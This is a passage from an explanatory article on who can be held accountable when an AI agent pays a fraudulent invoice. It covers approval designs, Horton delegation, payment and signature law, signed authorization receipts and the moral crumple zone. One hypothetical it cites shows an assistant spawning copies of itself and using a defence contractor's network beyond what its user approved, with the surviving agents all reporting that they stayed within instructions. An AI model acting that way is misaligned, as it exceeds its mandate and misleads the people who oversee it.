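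AAuth is another draft, by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. Each agent signs its requests with its own key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. As with DPoP, the signature shows which software sent a request, and a person has to consent in a separate step.

None of these four designs is a finished standard, though DPoP has been a published internet standard since 2023 and URL mode is part of the current MCP specification. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the Alliance for standardisation. He says AP2 defines how people share their consent and Verifiable Intent proves it. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reported at launch that Mastercard expected to build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service within months. Subramanian and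 Sengupta do not describe any trial of their tokens.

### The price of combining them

Adding an identity check takes away much of a link's convenience. A manager going on holiday can't forward the request to a deputy until an administrator adds the deputy to the list. This restriction is mostly the purpose of the check for approvals, but it is a bigger loss for agents. For example, an open AP2 mandate contains one agent's key, so that agent can't pass the mandate to a specialist.

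Every approval also depends on the identity provider. If it fails at ten to six, a payment that expires at six will have to wait. Whoever controls the provider has more power than any approver. In the macaroon example, they could issue a discharge for the finance manager without the manager's involvement. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that a macaroon could accept confirmation from any one of several sign-in services. This helps during a failure, but lets an attacker choose the weakest service. Requiring confirmation from two services would be safer but would fail more often.

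Identity checks are most inconvenient for outsiders, such as a lawyer with no account at the company. The company could accept a sign-in from the lawyer's own firm, if the firm has an identity provider and someone connects it to the company's system. It could also email the link and send a short code to a phone number already on file. A thief would then need access to both the mailbox and the phone, though the code wouldn't prove who the lawyer is.

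## Who can be held to account afterwards?

Suppose the fraud succeeds. Three weeks after the agent pays the invoice, the real Hartmann Paper asks for its money, and the company finds it sent €48,000 to a stranger. How useful the approval log is now depends on what the company wants from it, because people use "accountability" to mean at least four things.

Attribution means linking a recorded action to the person or program that caused it. The company wants to know who pressed "Approve".

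Proof for an outsider, such as the company's insurer or a court, cannot depend on trust in the company. An entry in the company's own database may satisfy its managers, but an insurer will ask who could have edited it.

Revoking the right party's access means cutting off whoever misused an approval without also cutting off everyone else.

Legal or moral responsibility is about who should bear the loss or the blame. If a finance manager admits pressing the button, we know who approved the action, but the manager may have been deceived. The person most at fault might be whoever left the account number out of the approval message months earlier.

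| | Design A: emailed link | Design B: sign-in and hardware key | Design C: two people, each with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Somebody used the link sent to the manager | Somebody used the manager's account and key | Somebody used two employees' accounts and keys |
| Proof to an outsider | The company's own log | A signature that others can check, if it covers the payment and the company kept the key's registration record | Two such signatures |
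| Revoking the right party's access | Easy if each person has their own link | Disable one account or key | Disable one, but payments stop unless there is a deputy |
| Responsibility | Open, since a thief may have clicked | Suspicion falls on the manager | Each approver can point to the other |

### Whom to blame for a bearer capability

Access lists make it fairly simple to assign blame, because the system tags every action with the user's account, which an administrator can look up and suspend. A capability works for whoever holds it, so critics argued that a capability system can't record who did what. Miller, Donnelley and Karp's *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* describes this as the one historical criticism of capabilities that nobody had answered by 2007, and says it had put some people off using them.

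They wanted to limit damage in advance and also respond to abuse afterwards. A wiki does both, because it lets strangers edit pages but not the page history, so its owners can restore a vandalised page and then suspend the vandal. Access lists help with the suspension but are poor at limiting damage, since any program a user runs, even solitaire, has all of that user's privileges. Capabilities seemed to be good at limiting damage but poor at supporting a response to abuse.

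Their answer is a protocol called Horton. Alice, Bob and Carol don't trust one another, and each runs some programs. Alice's program can already reach Carol's wiki page, and Alice wants Bob's program to work on it. With plain capabilities, Alice would give Bob a copy of hers, and Carol couldn't tell his edits from Alice's.

Under Horton, every connection passes through a small forwarding program at each end, labelled with the party at the other end. Alice's forwarder for the wiki page says "Carol", and Carol's says "Alice". Delegation then works like this:

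1. Alice's program sends Bob a request that mentions the page. Her forwarder for Bob intercepts it.
2. The forwarder asks Carol to create a new entrance to the page for Bob.
3. Carol creates one, labels it "Bob", wraps it so that only Bob can open it, and returns the package to Alice.
4. Alice's forwarder logs that she is asking Bob for a service, and sends him the request and the package. Bob's forwarder logs that the request came from Alice.
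5. Bob unwraps the package and creates his own forwarder, labelled "Carol", to reach the page.

Alice and Bob now have separate paths to the page. If Bob vandalises it, Carol can identify him from her log and close his path without affecting Alice's. Bob can also stop using the page if Carol's service is unreliable. None of their application programs have to change.

The wrapping in step 3 must stop Alice from getting Bob or Carol blamed for her own actions. If Alice could open the package, she could use the new entrance herself and Carol would blame Bob. Sealing the package for Bob prevents this, but Alice could still substitute a package containing a fake entrance, and Bob would blame Carol for whatever Alice did next. So the package contains only a means of asking Carol for the entrance. Bob seals his reply so that only Carol can open it, and she then gives him the entrance directly.

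### What Horton leaves out

In Horton, "Bob" is whoever can open things sealed for Bob, much as a public key stands for whoever knows the private key, so Alice could create a second identity and call it Bob. Miller and colleagues accept that Carol can sensibly blame Bob instead of Alice only once she knows that Bob is independent of Alice. They explain how new relationships form from existing ones but leave aside how the first ones begin. Hardware keys have the same gap at enrolment.

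Nothing forces Alice to delegate this way, either. She could let Bob use her entrance, but Carol would then blame her for his edits. The risk of blame gives a careful person a good reason to follow the protocol, but it probably won't deter a hijacked agent.

Horton is also designed not to produce proof for outsiders. Each party keeps its own log, and Bob can write false entries in his and end up blaming the wrong party. The log is enough for Carol because she can close an entrance without a court's agreement, but an insurer deciding whether to cover €48,000 would want stronger evidence.

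So Horton does answer the criticism about blame, if blame means attribution and revocation. Carol can hold Bob to account only if she has some idea who he is, so Horton adds identities to a model that its supporters often said didn't need any.

### One link or five

If the company emails the same approval link to five directors, a click could have come from any of them, or from anyone else who saw one of the emails. If each director gets a separate link, the company can see whose link somebody used, but the server has to keep a list of which link it sent to whom, and links were supposed to make a list of users unnecessary.

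The company could also copy Horton's way of delegating. A director going on holiday would press "Delegate" and name a deputy, and the server would issue a new link labelled with both names. A director who forwarded the email instead would get the blame for whatever the deputy did.

Individual links are weaker than Horton, because only Bob can open a package sealed for Bob, while anyone can use a link sent to a director. A mail scanner or a thief may have clicked the link even if the director was careful. Individual links are therefore good for finding out where a leak occurred but a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

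### The Post Office's computer records

Logs tied to a sign-in can be just as misleading, and people trust them more. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Staff signed in with their own user names, and the system recorded transactions under those names. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, found shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as reliable, demanded that sub-postmasters make up the shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

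In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Some of these transactions would have looked as though someone at the branch had entered them. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

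The remote access is the better-known problem with relying on user names, and stronger authentication might have made some of those insertions easier to spot. It would not have prevented the software faults. A sub-postmaster could have touched a hardware key for every sale and still faced a false shortfall, because the sub-postmaster had made the sales but the system got the total wrong. Similarly, a finance manager might have approved a payment whose details the approval software then recorded incorrectly.

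The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and it and Fujitsu controlled the data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and sub-postmasters had little access to such evidence. A manager whose employer accuses them based on its own approval log would be in a similar position. They should at least be able to see the underlying records and any known faults in the software.

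### When a European payer denies approving

European payment law gives such records less weight under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually called the second Payment Services Directive or PSD2. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank, which holds the records, must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault, according to Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*.

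Proving all that may still not be enough. Under the same article, the recorded use of a card, sign-in or other payment instrument is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove that the payer authorised the payment, or was fraudulent or grossly negligent. If the bank alleges fraud or gross negligence, it must supply supporting evidence. A court can still find the log persuasive, but the bank can't treat it as conclusive.

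Some payments reach the bank through another company's software, as a payment made by an AI agent might. In an answer about such payments, the European Banking Authority said it expects the bank to keep evidence of the request it received and evidence that it followed the rules on strong authentication (EBA, 2023).

In a recent case, a Polish woman selling something online followed a link from a supposed buyer and entered her bank sign-in details on a fake site, and the buyer took about €700. Her bank refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent. In October 2026, the EU's highest court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent (Court of Justice, *Payment services*, 2026). The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them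 to the national authority. The bank can try to recover the money from the customer later, but must then prove the negligence.

The company in the invoice example would get less help from these rules. PSD2 allows a bank and a business customer to agree that Article 72 doesn't apply. The article also governs disputes between a bank and its customer, so it doesn't settle whether the company can blame its manager. And if the manager did approve the payment, it would generally count as authorised, even if the manager was deceived about who owned the account.

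Design A makes responsibility harder to assign if a thief clicks the approval link. Nobody at the company agreed to the payment, but the company's own payment software sent the bank a valid instruction. The bank would have a good argument that the company was responsible for the leak.

### The directive's replacement

The regulation that will replace these rules is not yet law. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to none. Parliament's economic committee approved the text on December 1.

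PSD2 requires a bank to prove that a disputed payment was "authenticated". The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 55 Evidence on authorisation and execution of payment transactions* (2023), would change that word to "authorised". A bank can prove authentication from its logs, but authorisation depends on whether the customer agreed.

The Portugal Brief explains that the regulation will also require a bank to refund consumers who were tricked into paying by a fraudster posing as that bank, provided they report it promptly to the bank and the police. The bank will have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. A payment to someone posing as a relative or a courier still counts as authorised. So would a payment to a false supplier, and a company wouldn't qualify for the refund anyway because it isn't a consumer.

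### American law on electronic signatures

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 9 attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act, and anyone can show this "in any manner", including with evidence of how well a security procedure works. A hardware key would be strong evidence, but an emailed link might be enough if other facts support it, such as a message from the manager an hour later asking whether the payment had gone out. The official comment treats software acting for someone as that person's tool, so an agent's act can count as its user's act.

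The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because software helped form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither law says that a valid signature proves the signer understood what they signed.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code sets a harsher rule for business bank transfers. If a bank and a company agree on a commercially reasonable procedure for verifying payment orders, and the bank follows it in good faith, the company can be bound by a payment that nobody there authorised. The company can usually shift the loss back to the bank only by proving that the thief didn't get in through an employee entrusted with payments or a source the company controlled. That would be difficult to prove if the thief had stolen the link from the finance manager's mailbox.

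So the same log can have very different effects depending on which law applies. Under Article 72, a recorded authentication doesn't necessarily prove that the payer agreed to the payment, but under Article 4A, a bank that followed the procedure may not have to prove agreement at all.

### Receipts for approvals

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a record that an outsider could check without trusting the company's database. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The IETF lists it as an individual draft, so it is one person's proposal and not a standard. The August version expires in February 2027.

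The approver uses their own key to sign a hash of the exact action together with the policy that required approval, the system that will act on it, a single-use number and an expiry time. In the draft's example, a $2.4 million transfer needs two such signatures within 15 minutes. Refusals are also signed. When the payment system accepts an approval, it marks the approval as used, and the approval service puts everything into a receipt, which it adds to a log.

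The log's operator publishes a signed summary calculated from all the entries in the log, so changing an old entry would change the summary. Each receipt includes a short proof that it was in the log. An auditor with the receipt, the log's public key and a trusted list of approvers' keys can check the receipt offline, even if the approval service has shut down. Unlike someone checking an ordinary macaroon, the auditor doesn't need a secret that could also be used for forgery.

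In the first version of the draft, in June, Schrock promised to bind "a named, accountable human approver" to an action. By August, Schrock promised only to bind "an enrolled approver key" and stated that a directory determines whose key it is. The new wording is more accurate, because whoever controls the directory could register their own key under the finance manager's name and produce receipts that pass every check.

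Schrock therefore wants the organisation, not the company running the approval service, to sign the directory. If the service runs the directory, an administrator or a group of existing approvers must confirm each new key. This protects the organisation from its supplier, but it protects the manager less well in a dispute like the Post Office's, where the organisation is the accuser. A manager in that position would want someone outside the organisation to have confirmed the key.

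A signature also doesn't prove when it was made. A thief who steals a key in June can sign an approval and date it May, and the signature will look the same as a genuine one. Only an independent record of the order of events, such as a log summary that somebody else saved in May, can expose this. A dishonest log operator might also show different logs to different people, who can discover this only by comparing the logs they were shown.

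According to the draft, a receipt doesn't prove that the approver understood the action, that the action was legal or that it happened. Schrock considers a false display, as at Bybit, the most serious risk, and leaves legal non-repudiation out of scope. These claims are much more cautious than Yubico's for its own framework. The draft also acknowledges that its three reference verifiers come from a single code repository, though an outside program passed 164 of the draft's tests in July.

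A missing receipt may be the most useful evidence. If company policy requires a receipt for every payment to a new account, a payment without one suggests that somebody bypassed the control. An investigator can notice this without identifying anyone.

Receipts also have to last. Schrock (2026), in *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence*, notes that some financial and health regulations require companies to keep such records for five or six years, during which attackers may learn to break the signature method. The draft proposes a way to keep old receipts verifiable. Keeping receipts also creates a privacy risk, because they preserve the agent's stated reason for asking, which may contain confidential details.

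### The moral crumple zone

Better records make it easier to identify the approver, but the approver may not be the right person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame a human operator for an accident in an automated system that the operator barely controlled. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

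One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, and the reactor was losing coolant through it. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean the valve was closed. Early accounts blamed operator error, although the panel had no light showing the valve's actual position.

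An approval screen can mislead in much the same way. Suppose the request for €48,000 reaches the finance manager after sixty stationery orders and leaves out the account number. The manager approves it in four seconds. The manager's is the only human name in the log, which doesn't show that the sixty orders came first or that the account number was missing.

Schrock recommends tracking how quickly people sign and how often they refuse. A company could use those figures to discipline a careless manager, but if nearly everyone signs within four seconds, the process is more likely to be the problem. A fair record would therefore include what the screen showed and how many requests the person had handled that day.

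An approver is a crumple zone only when they couldn't reasonably have judged the request or refused it. If the screen had shown the old and new account numbers together, and company policy had required the manager to phone the supplier about any change, a manager who didn't bother to call would have had real control and failed to use it.

### Many hands

If the manager isn't to blame, or not entirely, several other people might be. A developer gave the agent a payment tool that accepts any account number, somebody designed the approval message, and an executive set a target for paying invoices quickly. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to what an organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

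Thompson thinks organisations give up on individual responsibility too soon. On the standard view, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. The usual test of cause is whether the outcome would have happened without them.

In design C, each approver passes that test, because the payment needed both. The test is less useful under an m-of-n rule. If any two of three directors can approve a payment and all three do, each can truthfully say that it would have gone ahead anyway. Thompson points out that accepting this excuse from one person means accepting it from all of them, which leaves nobody responsible. The test should therefore count someone's act as a cause if it would have been necessary had the others' acts not been enough on their own. This covers all three directors, because each one's approval would have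 been needed if only one other director had approved.

Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who didn't foresee this particular invoice can still be held to account if they should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because they rewarded staff for approving payments quickly. "I had no choice" is also a weak excuse if the person had better options within the limits they faced.

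The individual faults may still look small beside the harm. Thompson would therefore also hold people responsible for the organisation's design. Investigators should ask who could have fixed the process and didn't. The organisation should then appoint particular people to monitor and change the process, so that everyone knows whom to ask if it fails again.

Those people need to be independent enough to criticise the process and close enough to understand it, and Thompson concedes that these requirements conflict. The developer who built the invoice workflow understands it best but has the most reason to defend it, while an outside auditor is more independent but understands it less. At many companies, probably nobody in particular decides what the approval screen shows, but a company that lets agents spend money could at least name someone to do so.

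Thompson also criticises investigations that avoid naming individuals, such as the American commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission aimed to identify lessons, but Thompson argues that wanting a full account is a reason to examine individual responsibility. However, people hide mistakes when they expect punishment, so a company might promise not to punish an approver who reports an error quickly, while still acknowledging that someone made it.

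### Agents that use other agents

When the invoice agent delegates, more parties handle the task. It might pass the email to another company's document-reading agent, which copies out the account number and then shuts down. By the time Hartmann Paper complains, only logs may be left to examine.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a similar example. A user taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in cheaper agents from another developer. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home connection has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the rest all report that they stayed within the user's instructions.

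The tap in this story is an approval, but even a complete record of it would show little more than that the user agreed to a faster connection. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need a record of each delegation after the tap.

Horton's labels would help here because they name a responsible party rather than a program. If the document-reading agent had received the invoice through a path labelled with its supplier's name, the label would still be in the log after the agent no longer existed. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) describes a growing number of drafts for signed receipts that cover delegation, policy decisions and human approvals, and proposes a way to combine them. The resulting chain could show where the false account number entered, as long as every company involved keeps its part.

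Today's law mostly treats agents as tools of the people and companies that use them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The invoice company still owes Hartmann Paper for the paper, and would similarly find it hard to escape that debt by blaming its agent or its agent's agent. Whether it can recover its loss from the document-reading agent's supplier depends largely on their contract, and software contracts often limit such claims.

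Arbel and colleagues think the law will need two kinds of identity for agents, which they call thin and thick. Thin identity ties every action to a human principal. Thick identity distinguishes the agents themselves, so that the law can penalise the right one when no human could have controlled it. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans, that could hold property and be sued. It would authorise its actions with a digital certificate, and agents inside it could receive limited parts of that authority.

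No legal system has such companies yet, and Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough. Someone who stole the certificate could also act in the company's name, so the company, like the finance manager, would have to answer whether an action was really its own. For the €48,000 payment, thin identity would give the company and its supplier most of what they need, which is to know whom to sue.
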